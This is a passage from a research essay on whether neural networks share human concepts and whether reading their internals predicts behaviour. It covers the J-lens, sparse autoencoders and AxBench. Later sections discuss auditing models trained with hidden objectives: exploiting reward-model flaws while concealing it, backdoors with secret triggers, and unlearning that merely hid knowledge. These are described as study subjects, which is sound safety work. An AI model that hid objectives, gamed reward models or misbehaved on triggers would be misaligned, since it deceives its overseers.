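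In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on the same statistical model of the world, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To test it, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each photograph and its caption, they listed the items each model represented most similarly, then counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models, and the score reached about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

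That is far from identical but well above chance. If a researcher lists 10 neighbours for each of 1,001 items, two unrelated models will share 10/1,000 of them on average, or 1%.

Other measures of similarity have a much higher chance level, and it rises with the size of the model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to a simple formula. Take two networks that have nothing to do with each other, whose activation lists contain dₓ and d_y numbers, and give both the same n inputs. Let C be the table of covariances between every number in one list and every number in the other. If the numbers are independent noise with a variance of 1, the expected sum of the squared entries of C is not zero:

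E‖C‖² = dₓ · d_y / (n − 1)

Centred kernel alignment, a popular measure, divides this sum by the product of the sizes of two similar tables, each comparing one network with itself. With 1,001 inputs, pure noise scores about 0.09 when both lists have 100 numbers and about 0.5 when both have 1,000, so wide models can look alike without sharing anything.

A second error is that deeper models have more chances to match by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

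Gröger and colleagues corrected for both errors by shuffling the pairs, so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. They then counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the global measures disappeared. The lists of nearest neighbours still agreed, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this agreement still grew with model size. The distances to those neighbours did not agree in the same way. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge on which items are near each other, and named this revised hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

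This is good evidence of something shared, but it doesn't show that models converge on a single underlying reality, which is what Huh and colleagues hoped to establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference and suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produced their data. In these experiments people produced the data by choosing what to photograph and writing the captions, so the results can't distinguish Wentworth's natural abstractions from the effect of shared human data.

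### Agreement with people

Psychologists have long compared people's concepts by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues put the same question to a language model and to a model that also accepts images, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. To account for the choices, they described each object with a short list of 66 numbers. Most of the 66 had a recognisable meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions behind human choices.

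Chen Shani and colleagues found a less complete match the same year. They used 1,049 words in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin, for example, is considered a more typical bird than a penguin). The language models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance, but their internal distances tracked typicality only weakly.

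Both studies suggest that models trained on human text have mostly familiar categories for everyday objects. Neither is strong evidence about the concepts a model uses while it works on a problem, because Du and colleagues inferred their 66 dimensions from the models' answers and both teams began with objects that people had already named.

### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee later joined Anthropic, where he and his colleagues used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for the concepts that models use while reasoning. They described the results in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap used the same tool on neurons.

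It improves on the older trick of applying a model's final prediction step to a middle layer. That trick works poorly in earlier layers, partly because layers don't all represent the same thing in the same direction. The J-lens corrects for this by measuring what the later layers would do with a small change. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t alters the stream in the final layer, at that position and at every later position t′. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

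J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then applied the final prediction step to the corrected stream:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the list of numbers, and W_U then scores each token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of the words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging across prompts mostly removes effects peculiar to one prompt. Suppose that raising one number in the stream by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in half of all prompts and does nothing in the rest. The average slope is then 1.5. If the increase had the same effect in only one prompt out of 1,000, the average slope would be near zero.

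Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 used human concepts as unspoken middle steps in answering questions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the lens returns "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations alone, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

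They are also a small part of what the model holds. The team calls the activations that it can build from a few lens directions at once, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To find out whether the rest did the same work, the team made an averaged direction for each unspoken middle step in 90 questions, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside:

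| What the team swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The part outside J-space held most of the variance but had little effect of its own. When the team removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and extract answers from it, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell, to nearly zero in the most severe version.

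Much of the model's work therefore takes place outside the J-space, and some of it is ordinary. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only at the tokens of the question about it. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. Similarly, Claude can decide where to break a line without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers do appear if someone asks for the line's length. A character count is a familiar human concept, so lying outside the J-space isn't evidence that a concept is alien.

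Gurnee's team compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the human brain uses to share information among its specialised parts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan, which a person can describe, with the posture adjustments a person makes without noticing. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find several close similarities between the J-space and the global workspace. If the resemblance holds up, it extends to organisation as well as content. But the brain relies on signals that loop back to earlier areas, which a single pass through a transformer lacks, and human thought includes images and intended movements as well as words.

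*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic requested from an outsider, reproduced the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better in Qwen than swapping the unspoken middle step. This leaves room for a simpler explanation in Qwen, that "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities and the model never takes two steps. In Claude, swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation.

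### Patterns that predict a label and mean nothing to people

The best example of an alien pattern comes from image classifiers. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice can change a classifier's label from "dog" to "frog". In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues at MIT argued that these failures, which many researchers had regarded as glitches, happen because the classifier responds to real patterns that people can't see.

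"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" distinguishes two kinds of feature. Let y be +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be a feature's value on image x. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust predicts the label on ordinary photographs but can indicate the wrong one when someone alters them slightly.

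To find out whether classifiers learn such features, the team built a set of photographs with wrong labels. They altered each training image just enough for a trained classifier to assign it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. In one version the class always moved one place along a fixed list, so a picture that any person would call a dog now carried the label "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels:

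| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal photographs, ten classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a random wrong class | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the next class on the list | 43.7% |

The last row is the most informative because every training picture that looked like a dog was labelled "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would have called real dogs frogs and scored below the 10% that guessing achieves. The trained network instead recognised many real frogs, though no picture labelled "frog" in its training looked like one. It must have learned the label from the tiny alterations, which look like faint noise to a person.

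An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others with different designs, and Ilyas and colleagues explain this by the classifiers having learned the same fragile patterns. Networks can therefore converge on a feature because it predicts labels, even if people have no concept of it, so agreement between networks doesn't show that a feature is a human concept. Yudkowsky's item 33 describes AI using concepts unlike ours, and this is an example, though in a classifier of small photographs.

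The result doesn't show how much of a modern model's knowledge is of this kind. A feature that flips under small pixel changes may still mean something to people, even if the changes themselves don't. Developers can train classifiers to resist such changes, which usually makes them less accurate on ordinary images but more reliant on patterns people recognise. The patterns a network relies on may reflect what its training rewarded more than any basic difference between brains and machines.

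### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It is therefore one of the few systems that let researchers test whether a network has human concepts because it learned from human data or because it deals with the same world. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and his colleagues found that they could compute many human chess concepts from weighted sums of its activations, including ones about the value of each side's pieces. AlphaZero can't have learned these from human games, so they must come from the rules of chess, since any strong player has to notice who is winning material.

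Lisa Schut and colleagues, also working with DeepMind, then searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked. They took positions where its search had considered a good continuation and a worse one, and looked for a direction in the activations that was stronger along the good continuation. They kept a candidate only if it seemed both new and learnable. To test whether it was new, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games described the direction better than activations from human games did. To test whether it was learnable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions.

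Four top grandmasters took part in the final study. Each tried to solve a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen in them, and then tried to solve new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody had explained the concepts to them in words, so they must have either learned from the examples or become used to this kind of puzzle. The study can't rule out the second explanation, because it had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers.

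If the concepts found in AlphaZero are real, they fit Chris Olah's guess about superhuman Go programs better than Yudkowsky's expectation. They lay outside human chess theory, but experts could learn them with effort, so they are not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict sense. However, the method kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so it would have discarded any that were too foreign for anyone else to learn.

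Medicine may offer a similar case. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reports that the company found a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve inside a model trained on epigenomic data, which describe the chemical marks that help control genes. This is an example of Olah's microscope idea, and doctors could use such a marker without representing it the way the model does. The claim is the company's own, and the best check would be for other researchers to test it on patients.

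Chess strategy and molecular biology are also where one would expect unfamiliar concepts to appear first. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay, distinguishes concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, from theoretical concepts and from concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess. The features people already use to classify dogs may be close to the best ones. But scientists keep replacing theories with better ones, and modern physics would have baffled someone in the year 500. The essay predicts that advanced systems will develop alien concepts mainly in mathematics, physics and new specialised fields.

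This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's order, in which the match is best for the physical world and worst for concepts that involve the thinker. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant gave "gluon", a particle from modern physics, as an example of a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker's internals. The two orders are only partly compatible. A system can have our concept of a gluon today and abandon it when it finds a better theory, just as physicists might. The mismatch would then reflect progress, which people could try to follow.

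### Yudkowsky's market

Yudkowsky set up a public test of his expectation on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The question is whether, by the end of 2026, we will have transparency into any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky judges the outcome himself.

The market's terms exclude much of what interpretability has found. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France wouldn't count, since early AI programs could store the same fact. Neither would finding a map of places by their coordinates, or rediscovering an algorithm that statisticians or neuroscientists knew by 2006. The reasoning is that old AI could do none of the impressive things language models do, such as inventing a funny joke, so an explanation of those abilities ought to contain something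 new. According to one comment on the market, a new or more compact way to represent interventions would count if it were learned from studying a language model.

Traders put the probability at 34% in January 2025 and 26% on 9 May 2026, when the market was still open. Anthropic published its workspace two months later, but it probably wouldn't qualify because the psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed the global workspace theory in 1988. Wave arithmetic and circles for the days of the week also rest on mathematics far older than 2006.

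A low market price is hard to interpret because traders may bet against a discovery if they think networks contain nothing very strange, or if they think networks contain strange things that no tool can read. One trader raised the first possibility by asking whether a model might consist entirely of a dozen or so known components arranged in complicated ways. If so, the answer would depend on whether the arrangement counted as new. Another thought that if researchers fully understood language models and the market still came out negative, Yudkowsky's category of unfamiliar patterns was probably not coherent. The market is a poor measure of how alien the models are. It does test whether interpretability has explained the abilities that set language models apart from older AI, and on that question the evidence so far supports Yudkowsky.

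### When the tools can return only human answers

Nearly all the evidence that networks use human concepts has a selection problem. A probe for "French" can find only French. An AI that describes a neuron has to use human language, and the J-lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. If a model had a concept without a human counterpart, these tools would often return the nearest human word, or an unreadable list that a researcher would dismiss as noise.

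Gurnee's team reports that some J-lens readouts make no sense to them, and that they don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. They chose questions with middle steps like "spider" and "China" because those steps have names, so the experiments couldn't have revealed a middle step without one. The team also found words such as "thinking" in the lens while the model held something in mind, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought. If these words showed that a model's concepts about itself are human, they would count against Yudkowsky, but the lens would have to show even a state peculiar to transformers as some word.

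Changing a lens's vocabulary can reveal different concepts. A single Chinese token often carries the meaning of several words. The reviewer's team found that four such tokens, which mean roughly "what does this mean?" or "this sentence", appeared in Qwen's lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and odd lines of verse. When the team steered against these tokens, the model recognised jokes and poems less often. The prompts were few and hand-picked, so the result is preliminary. If it is right, Qwen has a concept for a step in its own reading that would have been hard to identify using a lens with only English tokens. People can easily understand this concept, but other concepts missing from the lens's vocabulary may be harder to understand.

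A proper control would choose the parts to study without regard to whether they are readable. Researchers could take 1,000 directions or neurons whose removal most damages a model's predictions, both inside and outside the J-space. AI agents would describe each from half of its examples, and independent people would test the descriptions on the other half and on near misses. The agents would need the option to answer that no description fits.

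Researchers would also plant features with no human meaning. For example, they could train a network on text in which 500 words, picked at random, always predict a certain symbol. The best description of the resulting feature is the list itself, so an agent that offers a neat concept for it is wrong. Suppose that 90% of the real parts and 40% of the planted ones received descriptions that passed. If every truly human concept passes and the others pass as often as the planted ones, the real share of human concepts h satisfies:

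h + 0.4 × (1 − h) = 0.9

so h is about 83%.

The parts that nobody can describe would then need two more checks. Researchers would first test whether these parts recur in networks with other random starts and whether altering them changes the output, which would rule out most noise. Then, as in the chess study, they would show people examples without any words and test whether they could learn to predict the next ones. They would also give the same examples to another network. A feature would be a good candidate for an alien concept if the network learned it easily and people never did despite long practice, whereas a feature that people learned would be unfamiliar but not alien.

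Item 33 would be right about language models if features that match no human concept accounted for a large share of the predictions, especially on problems that need several steps of reasoning. If such features were rare and unimportant, and stayed so in more capable models, then models trained on human text would have mostly human concepts. Researchers should run the same test on networks that learned from proteins or from playing against themselves, because any human concepts found there couldn't be a by-product of human writing.

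## Whether understanding the parts predicts what the model does

Even if most of a model's concepts are human ones, someone who can read them may still not know what the model will do. Some researchers therefore count internals as understood only if reading them reveals something about behaviour that would be harder to learn another way, such as by asking the model. Nanda's pragmatic approach and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* apply a similar standard. The latter criticizes most studies of sparse autoencoders for measuring how well they rebuilt activations instead of whether they improved a task that matters in the real world.

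Understanding a model shouldn't be defined as being able to predict its behaviour better. The clock-arithmetic network is the best understood of all, yet someone who has studied its internals can predict its answers no better than someone with a pocket calculator. A detector can also predict behaviour from activations almost perfectly while nobody knows how the network produced that behaviour. But checking if an explanation improves predictions is still a good way to judge whether it is worth the effort, and it catches labels that only sound right, because a wrong label shouldn't improve anyone's predictions.

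### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users with harmful intentions. They collected harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They made some of the harmless ones look harmful by putting alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the text's words. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that weren't in the training prompts.

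The score was the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

An ordinary linear probe on all the activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected the dictionaries to do best. They reasoned that a detector using only a few meaningful entries should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training prompts, and those that used about 20 handled familiar prompts well but were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionaries on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

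The team also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. It scored less than 0.002 below the probe trained on the real activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the real activations. The information the dictionary left out therefore mattered most when the prompts were unusual.

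Smith and colleagues found this hard to interpret. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, because it depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts. The dictionary may also lack the right directions, or it may represent misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect dictionary should beat a probe on this task.

The dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in the data. An entry that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the probe benefited from the dictionary too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. Their dictionaries beat the alternatives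 on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

Smith and colleagues also cite dictionaries' weak performance at removing knowledge from models, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than dictionaries did. The successes they found were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The DeepMind team made basic research on dictionaries a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features, and the dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features.

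These results are evidence against dictionaries but not against reading internals, since the winning probe also reads activations. It found information about harmful intent that carried over to new jailbreaks, and it took much less compute to train than a dictionary. However, it doesn't show which concepts the model combined to produce that information.

### When it is easier to ask

A fair test also needs to include methods that don't use the model's internals, as *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did. It covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from the published labels of dictionary entries. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the rest. The test examples included near misses, such as a text about money lenders when the concept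 is a river bank.

The methods had to detect each concept in text and also make the model bring it into its answers. For the second task, an AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a 0 for anything scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by producing gibberish about the right subject. The averages over the four layers were as follows:

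| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering the answer (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
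| Dictionary entry, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Looking inside the model helped only slightly with detecting concepts. The best method that used activations scored 0.942, while counting words scored 0.914. The comparison somewhat favors word counting, because text written by a language model contains regularities that make a concept easier to guess. For steering, telling the model what to write worked much better than editing its activations.

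The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering the model. This would make sense if the weights that detect a concept differ from the vector that produces it. A researcher who had found a direction that detects a concept would have wrongly predicted the effect of steering along it.

Much of the dictionaries' poor performance in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the entry that best fitted the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They say the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing better entries didn't improve steering, however. A label that looks sensible next to a few examples can evidently be a poor guide to when an entry is active, which matters more for intelligibility than the dictionaries doing worse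 than a written instruction.

### In defence of the dictionaries

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated dictionaries. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, instead of having an AI describe each entry. They looked for entries active on posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each entry separately. On several sites, the entries steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though written instructions still did better. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model and dictionaries scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

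This is good evidence that some entries have the effects their labels describe. Jørgensen and Hansen had filtered for entries likely to affect the output, but removing that filter made only a modest difference. Their selection of the best matches limits the result more, because someone who needs to control a particular concept can't assume that the dictionary has a good entry for it. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than for products. They point out that it is unfair to expect an edit to the activations to beat an instruction when developers have trained the model to follow instructions.

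*Position* (2025) defends dictionaries differently, as tools for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. In AxBench and the harmful-intent test, researchers already knew the concept and had examples of it, but they can't train a probe for a problem they haven't imagined. A dictionary might reveal an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, or one that predicts patients' health.

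The question-mark entry fits this defence well, because the DeepMind team wasn't looking for question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with simpler tools, so researchers should also compare methods of discovery. A long list of readable entries counts as a discovery only if someone learns something from it that they would otherwise have missed.

### Looking for something hidden

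Reading internals has a clearer advantage when a model's behaviour is misleading. Barez and colleagues argue that safety training and attempts to provoke bad behaviour are not reliable against deception. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, they learned something that the original test scores didn't show, although editing activations can also cause bad behaviour instead of uncovering it.

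Researchers can check auditing methods by hiding something in a model, as Olah's team once did with image classifiers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models (the AI judges that score answers during training) and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues made a public copy of the model so that others could test their own methods on it.

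Such a game has a known answer, which most audits lack. But it is weak evidence about any one tool. As *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, people can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and they differ in skill. With four teams, it would be hard to separate the effect of the tools from that of the people. Finding one hidden objective also doesn't show that there isn't another.

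Shone and Dunlap ran a wider set of tests on neurons. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the words the J-lens returned for what they added to the model's output. Trained classifiers were usually still better at detecting harmful text, but the chosen neurons generally beat both similarity search and keyword search, and they steered about as well as trained methods.

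A classifier is therefore the better choice for anyone with good examples of harmful text. Neurons are more useful when nobody has examples, which is common with a new kind of misuse. The neurons' success is also evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because an agent that chose neurons using wrong descriptions would be unlikely to find good detectors.

Shone and Dunlap's audits are closer to the problem of hidden objectives. They took models that researchers had deliberately given unwanted behaviour, and compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training. Some models had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. Others had been trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and had come to behave badly more generally, or had picked up a trait from another model through apparently unrelated text. The extra training reused functions that neurons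 already had, so a change to a familiar neuron could be a clue to what the model had learned. Examining the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods worked from the weights.

Working from the weights is an important advantage because the changes that create a backdoor are there even when nobody uses the trigger. Someone who only talks to the model has to guess the trigger. But the auditors could compare the model with the original. If an unwanted behaviour developed gradually while a model was first learning from text, there would be no clean earlier version to use.

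Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about those facts, which suggested that the training had worked. But the models' internals showed that most of the methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors.

Companies have begun to use such tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic (2026) says that natural language autoencoders helped in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Each consists of two language models, one that describes a list of activations in words and another that tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. An auditor can read the description of a model's activations at a particular word.

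Anthropic reports that the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative during training, even though training rewarded only reconstruction. That reward doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the two models could converge on wording that encodes something different from what a reader takes it to mean. Anthropic was also auditing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the audit on Claude's activations.

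A plausible description of a feature can also fail to predict the feature's effect. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", for which three features all seem to concern blue. Only one of them changes the answer when researchers multiply its activation by a negative number. Closer inspection helps, since the examples that activate one of the others most strongly turn out not to be specific to blue. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, so the problem isn't unique to sapphires. They chose the groups because the features looked alike, so the groups don't show how often descriptions mislead.

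### Ordinary text and rare cases

Four days after Goodfire published its companion paper on neurons, the pseudonymous testingthewaters asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) what text the paper had used. The post argues that people took up interpretability because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether it predicts what a model does in new situations and tells a researcher more than the prompt alone would. Success on ordinary text is weak evidence of either.

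An average can hide the cases that matter. Tigges and colleagues switched off most neuron activations and accepted a 2.9% rise in loss. If the normal loss were 2, that would be a rise of 0.058. Suppose the removed activations are essential on one token in a million, and the loss on that token rises by 10 without them. The average would rise by only 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. That is 5,800 times smaller than the rise the team accepted, so nobody would notice it in the average, even if that token were the start of an attack on a hospital's computers.

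Testing more examples helps only slowly. Suppose a description of a neuron makes no mistakes on n random passages. The true error rate p could still be as high as the value for which such a clean result has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 passages without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 mistakes in a million passages. This limit applies only to text like the test passages, not to text an attacker finds by searching for exceptions.

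The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random nonsense, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, and documents that developers emphasise late in training, such as the instructions that govern a model's conduct. Goodfire's descriptions might do well on all of these, but results on ordinary text can't establish that.

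A good reply is that an explanation of a mechanism can hold beyond the examples that led to it. The OpenAI team that found the bracket circuit used it to correctly predict that long lists would confuse the model. Goodfire's descriptions led to new text that activated neurons more strongly than any known example. The linear probe for harmful intent worked on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. A neuron adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the residual stream, whatever the prompt.

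That last point is true of what a neuron adds, but a strange prompt can still activate neurons in combinations that no researcher has examined, and Nanda objects to relying on labels for this reason. In the DeepMind test, the dictionaries lost the most information on unfamiliar prompts, as we would expect if the rare-case argument is right. So far, the evidence supports that argument more strongly for dictionaries than for probes. The bracket circuit is tiny, and the evidence is too limited to decide the matter for neurons.

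Behavioural testing has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that no tester tries, the tests will miss it. Researchers who study the model's internals have a chance of finding the mechanism in advance, because the weights that produce the behaviour exist before anyone supplies the trigger. Shone and Dunlap's audits suggest that this can work when researchers have planted the behaviour and kept the original model. The risk of hidden misbehaviour is a good reason to look inside a model, but finding nothing there does not yet justify trusting it.

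A larger auditing game would test the claim properly. Researchers would prepare several hundred models, half with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, and give the rest harmless extra training so that false alarms could be counted. They would keep the triggers out of all the text used to describe neurons or train dictionaries. AI agents, which can start each game without remembering the last, would do the auditing with equal time and computing power. One group would see only prompts and answers, a second would also have linear probes, and a third would have neuron descriptions or dictionaries as well. None would have the original models. Before running anything, each agent would predict how the models would respond to the strange kinds of text that testingthewaters listed.

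If the agents with descriptions found many more of the hidden behaviours than the others, with no more false alarms, and predicted the strange cases better, then people could learn things about behaviour from understanding the parts that they couldn't learn more easily another way. If probes alone did as well, reading activations would be useful but the explanations would add little. If the agents that saw only prompts and answers did as well as the others, researchers would have to justify interpretability by what they learn from it about networks, at least until they had better tools.
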